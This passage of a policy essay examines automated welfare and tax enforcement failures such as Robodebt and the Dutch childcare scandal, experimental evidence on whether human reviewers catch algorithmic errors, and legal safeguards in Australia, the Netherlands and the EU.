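The agency later re-examined its fraud findings from this period and completed the work in 2017:

| How the agency had reached the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85 per cent |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44 per cent |

In total, about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings, or 70 per cent, were wrong. An earlier stage of the review had covered 22,427 automated findings and put their error rate at 93 per cent.

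The agency did not assign cases to staff or the computer at random, so we can't conclude that involving a person roughly halved the errors. If the computer tended to finish the cases in which nobody replied, staff would have seen more of those in which the claimant had sent an explanation. They would then have made fewer mistakes even if they were no more accurate than the program on the same cases. If staff instead received the more complicated disputes, the comparison could understate the benefit of human involvement. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a brief look at the file.

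Even without a comparison, the 44 per cent figure shows that nearly 10,000 findings of fraud were wrong although a member of staff had taken some part in them. The errors were about whether claimants had committed fraud, so some of them may still have received too much benefit by mistake.

### Bills for people who do not reply

In 2022 the Dutch tax office sent estimated income tax bills to about 79,000 people who had not filed a return after two reminders, and fined them as well. *Tax office criticised for overestimating income for late payers* (Darroch, 2026) reports that government inspectors reviewed these bills in June 2026.

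About 14,000 of the 79,000 then filed a return, so the inspectors could compare the estimates with real incomes. The tax office had overestimated the income of 90 per cent of them. Their average estimated bill was €12,609, while the correct average was €3,958. Six in ten owed nothing or were due a refund.

The 90 per cent probably does not hold for all 79,000 people, because those with an inflated bill had a strong reason to file a return, while those whose income the office had underestimated had a good reason not to. But even if every other estimate was right or too low, about 12,600 people, or 16 per cent, received a bill based on too high an income. The true share is likely to be higher, because many people who do not file are, as the inspectors noted, ill, have trouble with Dutch or cannot get hold of their documents. These problems may make it just as hard for them to challenge a bill.

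These estimates are easier to justify than Robodebt's averages. Taxpayers have a duty to file, and a tax office that never billed people who failed to file would reward them for it. But this doesn't justify an estimate that is three times too high. A wrong estimate can also affect other decisions, since the government uses people's recorded income to set their contribution to long-term care and decide whether they qualify for legal aid.

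Australia's tax office recently had to defend letters it sent to employers about unpaid superannuation, the retirement contributions they must make for their staff. The letters relied on data matching. According to Tse (2026), in *ATO faces the music over alleged incorrect SGC data saga*, one insolvency specialist had more than 30 examples that warned of a possible audit unless the business paid or proved the data wrong. On 17 November 2026 the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, confirmed that the office had paused the letters while it improved its processes.

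The tax office said that employers leave more than A$7 billion of about A$120 billion in contributions unpaid each year, and that it had collected A$2.2 billion in such liabilities (Tse, 2026, *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations*). It has also said that it does not use artificial intelligence to make compliance decisions or determine what taxpayers owe (Santhebennur, 2026, *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations*).

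The first argument matters because workers lose retirement savings if the office does nothing. But the amount collected is a poor measure of accuracy, since a small business may pay a wrong demand to avoid an audit. The statement about artificial intelligence doesn't show that the letters are accurate either, because Robodebt's averaging produced wrong debts and required only simple division. The office could answer its critics more directly by publishing how many of the letters were wrong.

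### Silence, and the systems nobody investigates

In most of these systems, the agency treated a missing reply as information about the person. Robodebt averaged the income of people who did not respond, Michigan could label them fraudsters, and the Dutch tax office estimated their earnings. Australian job seekers who do not get back in touch can lose their benefit. Agencies need some way to handle missing replies, or people could avoid any obligation by ignoring their post. But people fail to reply for many reasons, and those who are ill, homeless or whose recorded address is out of date are both less likely to reply and less able to undo the result. A reminder or a short suspension is easier to reverse than a debt or a finding of fraud.

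These cases can show how automated enforcement systems fail, but not how often, because investigators usually look at a system after people have complained about it. Suppose a country has 100 such systems and 10 of them do serious harm. If investigators examine nine of the harmful ones and three of the others, they will find serious harm in 75 per cent of the systems they examine, although the true share is 10 per cent.

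Audits of systems that have not caused a scandal show mixed results. In 2022 the Algemene Rekenkamer examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that three met all its basic requirements. The other six had weaknesses including poor control over the algorithm's performance, possible bias and inadequate protection against unauthorised access. The auditors checked how well each organisation managed its algorithm but did not recalculate a large sample of individual decisions. Meeting the requirements therefore does not guarantee lawful decisions, as DEWR also had quality checks in place while it was unlawfully cancelling benefits.

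## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors

The usual remedy for wrong automated decisions is to have a person check them first. Michigan's error rates can't be used to measure how much this helps, but experiments that assign advice at random come closer to measuring it.

Reviewers may accept a computer's output when other evidence should make them doubt it, which is called automation bias. For example, an officer might approve a debt that a payslip in the file contradicts. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. An official might believe a high risk score for a foreign father but dismiss the same score for a Dutch one. People can also distrust software so much that they reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Reminding staff that software makes mistakes might reduce automation bias, but it could worsen algorithm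 aversion and leave selective adherence unchanged.

### The Dutch experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making*, tested for automation bias and selective adherence in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

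| Experiment | Participants | Automation bias | Selective adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | Not found | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | Not found | Found |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | Not found | Not found |

In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency was about as strong when the advice came from the human expert as when it came from the algorithm.

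In studying automation bias, the researchers tested only whether people trusted an algorithm more than an expert. People who trusted both too much would have shown no difference.

The third experiment took place shortly after the benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination and biased algorithms, so they no longer followed the stereotype. That is plausible, but the researchers had not tested a group of civil servants before the scandal for comparison. The civil servants might always have been less prone to this bias than the participants in the second experiment, or they might have recognised what the researchers were looking for. If the scandal did cause the change, the effect could fade as civil servants forget the scandal or leave the service.

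### Professionals who received discriminatory advice

In 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany would correct a program that discriminated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

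The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers under time pressure and decide how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people as applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose did well.

One group of 460 professionals decided without advice from a program. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

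The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory program as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those who used the fair program showed no gender preference, and those who used the discriminatory program favoured men. The discriminatory program also biased choices against Italian applicants, while the fair one did not reduce nationality bias.

Yet even when a program graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Reviewers can therefore ignore much of a program's advice and still pass on its bias.

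Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair program partly to suit their own preferences. But those preferences affected choices by about the same amount with advice from either program as with no advice, so the study provides weaker evidence of selective adherence than the second Dutch experiment does.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. An official whose managers want savings is in a similar position. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

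### Caseworkers with a faulty chatbot

A more recent experiment comes closer to benefits work. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. These caseworkers help people apply for food assistance and had about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a cash gift from a relative counts as income. (It does, and a client who heard otherwise could later face a demand for repayment.)

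A control group of 31 caseworkers answered the questions without help. The other 94 saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and chose how many were wrong, so the chatbots' accuracy ranged from 53 to 100 per cent.

For the 35 questions on which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the shares of correct answers were:

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
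|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 questions | 38% | 73% | 19% |

The fall in accuracy on easy questions is the most worrying for anyone relying on human review. Three quarters of the control group answered correctly, but fewer than a third of caseworkers did when the chatbot suggested a wrong answer. Many people who could have caught the error evidently trusted the suggestion over their own knowledge.

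Caseworkers also had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was (the correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04). They reported following about 70 per cent of suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between accurate and inaccurate chatbots. They also rejected much correct advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly.

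Even so, the chatbots raised caseworkers' overall accuracy from 49 to 70 per cent. The least accurate ones, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, raised it to 57 per cent. An agency that measured only average accuracy would count such a tool as a success, even though it made staff less accurate on the questions it got wrong, which are the ones reviewers are supposed to correct.

The control group saw no advice from a human expert, so this experiment cannot show whether people trust a computer more than a colleague.

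### From test questions to real cases

Nobody in these experiments could lose a home because of a wrong answer. The hiring professionals earned about €6 on average and the bankers about €4.40. The caseworkers had agreed not to look anything up, and they spent a median of about 37 seconds on each question. About 37 per cent of them failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully.

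It is unclear which way this distorts the results. Officials might take more care over a real family's case, and they can phone people or consult a manual. But they also work through similar files for months, which causes boredom that a half-hour test cannot reproduce.

Studies of child protection offer evidence from real cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program helps staff decide which reports of neglect to investigate by predicting whether a child will be removed from home. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that when the program displayed wrong scores, staff overrode many of them. They had the details of the report as well as the score.

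Eiermann and Fitzpatrick, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that child welfare workers seldom changed their decisions to match an algorithm's scores. The workers thought the algorithm lacked knowledge of families' circumstances, though they did not object to algorithms in principle. In a field experiment reported in *Better Together?* (2025), a score seemed to draw workers' attention to information the score had not captured. The researchers calculated that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

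These findings are more encouraging than the laboratory ones, but a worker who ignores a program's score has not necessarily corrected an error. American judges often detain people despite risk scores that favor release, and in several places they have been harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Dutch officials' use of nationality shows that staff can also introduce bias without using a computer's output.

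Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency a list of cases drawn up either by their managers or by an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, because managers used their discretion to match cases to analysts better than the algorithm did. This is a benefit of human judgement, but a case finished on time is not necessarily decided correctly.

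### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Lawmakers have often required human review without evidence that it works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

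Green argues that most research shows people cannot do what human oversight policies expect of them. They misjudge which outputs are wrong, and explanations of an algorithm's answer can make them trust it more even when it is mistaken. An agency can also easily satisfy a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each result without examining it.

The second part of the argument is that ineffective oversight can do more harm than no oversight. If a program is too unreliable to use alone, adding a reviewer makes it look safe enough to adopt. The vendor and the agency's leaders can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, their chief, who had also said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

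Green finds the same problem in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing because they kept their discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence because he would have received it without the score. But a risk score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and a judge's freedom to ignore the score is not enough to justify those changes.

Robodebt partly fits this account. The manual step that the department restored in 2017 made the scheme look more careful, while averaging continued for more than two years. But Green's argument does not rule out effective review of debts. Much of the evidence is about predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and a reviewer may be no better than the program at making them. A debt depends on past earnings, which an officer with the right payslip can work out more accurately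 than by averaging.

Green would keep human oversight of algorithms, but an agency would first have to justify using one and show that the planned oversight works by testing it on the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers behind an experiment on how education experts correct wrong marks makes a similar complaint about schools, saying that people tend to assume oversight works instead of testing it.

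### Time, evidence, authority and feedback

One reply to Green is that many reviewers fail because of their working conditions, and that review can work if staff have time to examine a case, evidence independent of the program, authority to reject its result, and feedback on their mistakes. Researchers have tested some of these conditions much better than others.

Giving reviewers more evidence has the best experimental support. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions, further information about the patient's case, or both. The case information improved their diagnoses, while the predictions made no difference on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Reading a scan differs from checking a debt,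 but the result supports giving reviewers information that the computer did not use.

A reviewer who sees only the agency's records may be unable to spot a mistake. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which Avola, a tool that helps Dutch caseworkers decide on benefits, uses out-of-date personal data. The caseworker is supposed to notice this. If she doesn't, an eligible person may be refused benefits even though a human made the final decision.

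The authority to overrule a computer does not seem to be enough on its own. The caseworkers in Los Angeles and the professionals in Italy and Germany were free to reject any advice, but wrong advice still influenced them. Reviewers do need that authority, because an official who must approve the computer's result cannot correct an error even if she sees it.

None of these experiments directly compared rushed reviewers with unhurried ones. Earlier studies cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that time pressure and complex tasks may increase reliance on a computer's advice, and that having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. Reviewers may also save effort even when they have enough time. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people tried less hard when the AI's prediction looked confident.

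Feedback is the least tested of the four. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for it, along with clearer guidance on when to override, but the study did not compare people who received feedback with people who did not. Reviewers would probably learn from finding out which debts they had wrongly approved, but how much they would learn is unknown.

Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Training can also reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it.

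All these measures help a reviewer to notice a wrong result, which would not have softened the all-or-nothing approach.

### What a catch rate means for claimants

Suppose an agency's software prepares 1,000 debt notices, 300 of them wrong, and a reviewer checks them before they go out. She catches 40 per cent of the wrong ones and never cancels a correct one. These figures are illustrative, as are the variations below:

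| Illustrative situation | Wrong notices caught | Wrong notices sent |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 300 |
| Reviewer catches 40 per cent | 120 | 180 |
| Caseload pressure halves her catch rate to 20 per cent | 60 | 240 |
| She catches 40 per cent but sees only half the wrong notices | 60 | 240 |

Review at the higher rate spares 120 people a false debt, which is worthwhile. It also leaves 180 people with a false debt that a reviewer has approved, which may make it harder for them to persuade the next official that the debt is wrong.

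The last row matters because agencies often send only some cases to staff. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewer, as well as on her competence. For example, if the agency sends her only the cases in which someone replied to a letter, she will never see errors affecting people who did not receive one.

Caseload pressure can also be hard to see in an agency's statistics. Suppose the reviewer's catch rate fell to 20 per cent because her manager gave her 2,000 notices to check in the time she used to spend on 1,000. If 600 of them are wrong, she still catches 120, but 480 wrong notices now go out. A manager who counts completed reviews would conclude that her productivity had doubled.

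Improving the software may help more than adding a reviewer. If the software produced half as many wrong notices, 150 would go out without review, compared with 180 if the reviewer caught 40 per cent of the original number. Doing both would leave 90.

An agency has to measure how often its reviewers catch errors to know which situation it is in. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains why this can be difficult: in matters such as fair hiring, people may disagree about what the right decision was, so nobody can be certain that the computer's output caused the reviewer to make a mistake. Past earnings are easier to establish. An agency could take a random sample of the notices its reviewers had approved, check them against pay records and count how many notices were wrong.

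## Which safeguards would have stopped the schemes

Checking a sample of debts against pay records helps only if someone is required to do it and to act on the result. Both countries have changed their laws since the scandals. Australia has mostly worked on appeals and disclosure, while the Netherlands has mostly softened its rules.

### Australian law at the end of 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations on automation. In Recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts would have access to the business rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider a body that could audit automated decisions for technical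 quality, fairness, bias and ease of use. That list does not include legality, and Robodebt's main fault was that it was unlawful, so the auditor's mandate would need to include legality explicitly.

In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the commission's numbered recommendations, some only in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Accepting these two recommendations committed the government only to considering them. It rejected a separate proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents.

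A public consultation on the framework ended in January 2025, and the Attorney-General's Department summarised it in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). Carney complains that the consultation paper neglected who would monitor and enforce the rules. In July 2026 the Australian Government again promised to develop a framework, in its *AI Consumer safety priorities*, three years after the commission recommended one.

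Independent MP Kate Chaney has tried to go faster. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would require agencies to disclose where they automate, let a person override high-risk decisions and give people a quick right to review. She says an algorithm made the final funding decisions in a recent aged care system for most of a year. The bill would also create a public register and have the Ombudsman audit systems, according to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). OPAX records no progress since Chaney introduced the bill on 7 September.

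From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy policies must disclose automated decisions that could significantly affect people, according to the *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from the OAIC, the national privacy regulator. The duty covers government agencies as well as companies. They must list the kinds of personal information their programs use and the kinds of decisions those programs make or substantially help to make, as Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains. The duty still applies if a person checks the output, according to Neely's *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026).

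Fixed-rule software like Robodebt's falls under this duty. But a department could comply by stating that it uses tax records to assess debts, without mentioning that it divides a year's pay by 26. A further privacy bill was still a draft when the Attorney-General's Department closed its *Privacy Reform* (2026) consultation in September, and job seekers were still waiting for the Digital Protections Framework.

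### Dutch changes to the rule

The 2019 decree on proportional calculation is the most useful Dutch change for the mother who left €200 of her fees unpaid, because it helps her even if no one decides that her case is exceptional.

In 2020 parliament also added a hardship clause to the general act on allowances, sixteen years after the Council of State recommended one. The clause allows exceptions where the law produces seriously unfair results.

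A wider reform has moved more slowly. In 2023 the government began circulating a draft bill to strengthen the protections in the General Administrative Law Act, and it was still preparing the bill in 2025. The bill was meant to give officials more room to avoid disproportionate results even when another statute dictates the outcome, a problem the Harderwijk judgment largely did not address.

Successive cabinets have also planned to replace the childcare allowance with a direct payment from the state to childcare providers, covering a fixed share of the cost whatever a working parent earns. Parents could no longer run up a debt by underestimating their income, and they would not have to repay money they never received. Officials would still need a rule for parents who turn out not to have worked enough to qualify. The start was first planned for 2025, but by that year it had been postponed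 to 2027 and then to 2029.

### European rules and fixed-rule software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right applies whether the program learned from data or follows rules written by people, so it would have covered Robodebt's online phase had that phase run in Europe.

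The EU's limits on automated decisions would not necessarily have stopped Robodebt, because national law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. Dutch law does so for decisions that an agency needs to make for a public task and that involve no profiling. A European government could probably have run a similar scheme after passing the right statute, though it would have had to tell people about the automation and explain its logic.

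Article 22 would have done even less to stop the all-or-nothing approach, because officials made those decisions themselves. Article 22 probably does not cover the risk classification model either. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, but the officials who decided Dutch claims did not see the model's score. Carney notes that predictions of suspicion do not currently count as decisions in either Australian or EU law.

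Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. In February 2026 it replaced article 22's general ban with rules that allow most automated decisions, subject to safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

The EU AI Act is stricter about benefits but covers fewer programs. It classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The developer must manage risks, test accuracy and design the system so people can oversee it. The agency must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

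The act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The act therefore doesn't cover Robodebt's averaging program, which issued the debts. The Dutch model learned from examples, so it would count as AI and probably as high-risk, although a lawyer could argue that choosing a claim for checking is different from assessing eligibility. However, the model played a limited part in the Dutch scandal.

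Carney rejects risk categories for welfare altogether. The errors in Australia's income apportionment were small in any one fortnight, so a regulator might have called the system low-risk, even though the errors led to at least 100,000 wrong payments.

### Carney's stress test

Carney imagines an Australian government trying again after the reforms, with one of two schemes. The first is the same as Robodebt except that it is legal, because Robodebt ended only when it lost on a point of law. The second uses a language model or similar system, and the promised savings are equally attractive. He doubts that either scheme would have ended under the old safeguards without a change of government.

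He first asks whether people would discover what was happening. By March 2018, any interested Australian could have known that Robodebt used crude automation, but even the experienced barrister in the test cases did not know exactly how it worked. The new privacy duty would reveal that a program was in use, but not how it worked. Cabinet documents would remain secret, and a freedom of information request would help only someone who already suspected automation.

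He also asks whether they could appeal. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, is free and informal for social security cases. Yet he calculates that only about one in 2,000 Robodebts reached an outside review, though Kyrou's count of 545 tribunal decisions would make it about one in 1,500. Claimants must still go through an internal review first, for which the department allows itself 49 days.

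The reforms go furthest on the third step, turning one person's successful appeal into a remedy for everyone affected. The tribunal can publish its reasoning with names and identifying details removed. Its president can send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must take into account. The president can also refer a systemic problem to ministers, departmental heads and the Administrative Review Council, a revived oversight body. The department then has three months to report what it has done.

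The referral power has had one early test, in December 2024, when the president referred the apportionment problem to the council, which declined to hold an inquiry. The tribunal did not detect the unlawful job seeker cancellations. By the end of July 2025 it had published only 104 social security decisions, though it had finalised 4,358 such cases by the end of June.

Finally, Carney asks whether the government would act once the fault was public. Australian officials suspended recovery of the apportionment debts fairly quickly after a tribunal ruling in 2024. Britain had a similar problem with Universal Credit, its main benefit, but refused to change the system because rebuilding it would cost too much. A government that has already counted the savings in its budget also has a strong reason to refuse.

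Carney concludes that the reforms protect individuals better but are "quite insufficient" against large-scale errors. He wants full disclosure of the rules and a regulator that has enforcement powers and looks for harm without waiting for complaints.

One appeal can be enough to stop a scheme. Carney, as a tribunal member, ruled against averaging in March 2017. Under today's law, the tribunal could have published that ruling, confirmed it through the senior panel and required the department to answer within three months. The scheme might then have collapsed two years earlier, even though few people appealed.

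I think that reply works for Robodebt as it actually was.

A ruling is weaker protection against the schemes that Carney imagines. If parliament had made an average valid evidence of a debt, no single ruling could have ended the practice, and each person would still have needed a payslip to dispute the debt. A language model might make a different mistake in every file, so a ruling on one would have little bearing on the next. Even a prompt ruling takes time, and a department that sends 20,000 letters a week sends 260,000 in three months.

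### Six safeguards against two schemes

Stopping a scheme before it starts avoids that delay. The table gives the likely effect of six safeguards, some of which act before launch and others afterwards:

| Safeguard | Robodebt | All-or-nothing approach |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sign-off | Blocks it or forces a new law | Probably lets it through |
| Pilot with measured error rates | Exposes the false debts | Finds few errors |
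| Human review before a demand | Prevents many false debts if staff get pay records | Changes little |
| Hardship clause | Changes little | Helps some parents |
| Published rules | Brings an earlier challenge | Changes little |
| Automatic halt when reversals rise | Works if it counts the right cases | Stays silent until 2019 |

The royal commission recommended that every budget proposal state whether it needs new legislation, include any legal advice on the question and say whether the government's solicitor agrees. It would have been hard to tell cabinet that the Robodebt proposal needed no legislation if the 2014 advice had been attached. Officials could still have hidden the problem by describing the plan vaguely, as they did in 2015. Ministers could also have asked parliament to legalise the method, which would have produced Carney's first scheme.

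Legal review would probably not have stopped the Dutch all-or-nothing approach, since the state advocate had called the strict reading of the law arguable and the highest court then accepted it.

A small pilot could have measured the error rate precisely enough to justify stopping the launch. Suppose the Australian department had checked 500 randomly chosen debts against pay records and found 150 of them false. The share of all debts that were false would very likely be between 26 and 34 per cent. At two hours each, the checks would take 1,000 hours. The department already had a similar warning in its 2014 analysis, so a pilot would also have needed an error limit that officials could not ignore.

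Carney doubts that a government would run a real pilot of a large savings measure, because governments keep such plans secret until the budget. The government could still launch the measure as a trial after the budget, but the finance department would have to accept that the savings might shrink.

A pilot of the Dutch scheme could have found almost no errors, because the signatures really were missing. It would have had to compare each repayment demand with the size of the parent's mistake to expose the problem.

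Human review would not have stopped the Dutch scheme, for much the same reason. In Australia, its success would have depended on whether reviewers had to obtain evidence, because in experiments people often approve a wrong answer when a computer suggests it.

A hardship clause could have helped more in the Netherlands than in Australia. Australian law already let officials waive some debts in special circumstances, but a waiver is little use to people who owe nothing. A clause could have helped some Dutch parents, provided officials did not regard them as fraudsters, but such clauses suit rare cases better than rules that are routinely harsh.

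Publishing Robodebt's averaging formula would have let any welfare lawyer see the flaw in 2016. Governments sometimes object that disclosure helps cheats, but that is a stronger reason to withhold the indicators that select claims for checking than the formula that calculates a debt, since people are entitled to know how much they owe and why. Secrecy did not sustain the Dutch all-or-nothing approach, which court judgments had described for years, but publication would have exposed the Dutch model's use of citizenship.

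An automatic halt would force an agency to stop issuing demands once the share of them overturned passed a set limit. If that share had been based only on internal reviews, Robodebt might have continued, since many of those reviews repeated the income averaging. Including tribunal decisions would have triggered the halt in 2017. The department could have avoided this by cancelling debts before a hearing, so the measure would also have to include withdrawn debts and, ideally, a random sample of unchallenged debts. In the Netherlands, a low reversal rate would have wrongly suggested that the system was working.

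Services Australia has promised to pause any automated system that stops meeting its standards. Officials took months to halt the unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments, which shows why a fixed trigger for pausing is better than a promise. The conditions for restarting matter too. In *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026), advocates object that the government resumed some penalties without showing how it had dealt with the unfair and unlawful decisions.

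### The case for fixed rules

Most of these safeguards slow an agency down or give its staff more to decide, and both have drawbacks. Under a fixed rule, two people with the same facts get the same result, however well they argue and whoever handles their file. Claimants can work out in advance what they will receive. Fixed rules also leave less room for prejudice. Dutch fraud staff chose to single out Ghanaians and Bulgarians, which a rule based only on childcare costs could not do. A rule can also contain prejudice, as the citizenship indicator did, but an auditor can find it in one place and remove it for everybody.

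Speed matters to claimants too, since many need the money before an official could read their file. Chaney (2026) argues in *Automated Decision-Making in Government* that clear legal limits would let agencies automate more, because people would trust the results.

The proportional calculation that replaced the all-or-nothing approach is also a fixed rule, and a computer can apply it to the mother's invoices and produce a fair result. Fixed rules work well when the agency has the facts it needs and small mistakes have small consequences. Robodebt lacked the facts, and the Dutch practice attached enormous consequences to small mistakes. An agency can also automate payments and decisions in the claimant's favour while having staff make any decision to take money away.

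### What human review would cost

Suppose the Australian department had sent 20,000 notices a week, as it did in late 2016, but had an official spend two hours on each one first. That is 40,000 hours of work a week, or about 1,111 staff at 36 hours each. The number depends heavily on how long a review takes:

| Time per notice | Staff needed |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 278 |
| 2 hours | 1,111 |
| 5 hours | 2,778 |

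These figures assume that nobody takes leave. If each official works 44 weeks a year, two-hour reviews need about 1,300 people.

The department originally planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments. Reviewing all of them would take about 1.73 million hours, or nearly 1,100 years of one person's work. At an assumed A$120,000 per official per year, the reviews would cost roughly A$130 million, about 12 per cent of the A$1.1 billion the government expected to save and much less than the A$660.5 million it later paid in settlements.

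Review would therefore have been affordable if the expected savings had been real. But proper checks would have cancelled many of the debts those savings depended on, so the scheme might not have paid for itself. The two-hour figure is also a guess, and it leaves out the work employers would have to do to find old pay records.

The department could have hired fewer people and taken longer. A team of 100 could review 1,800 notices a week and would need more than nine years to finish. It would sensibly start with the largest discrepancies and stop when the money recovered no longer justified the work, which is close to what the department did before 2015.

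The workload would have been much smaller in a Dutch case like CAF 11. Spending two hours on each of the 232 families would have taken 464 hours, or about 13 weeks for one official.
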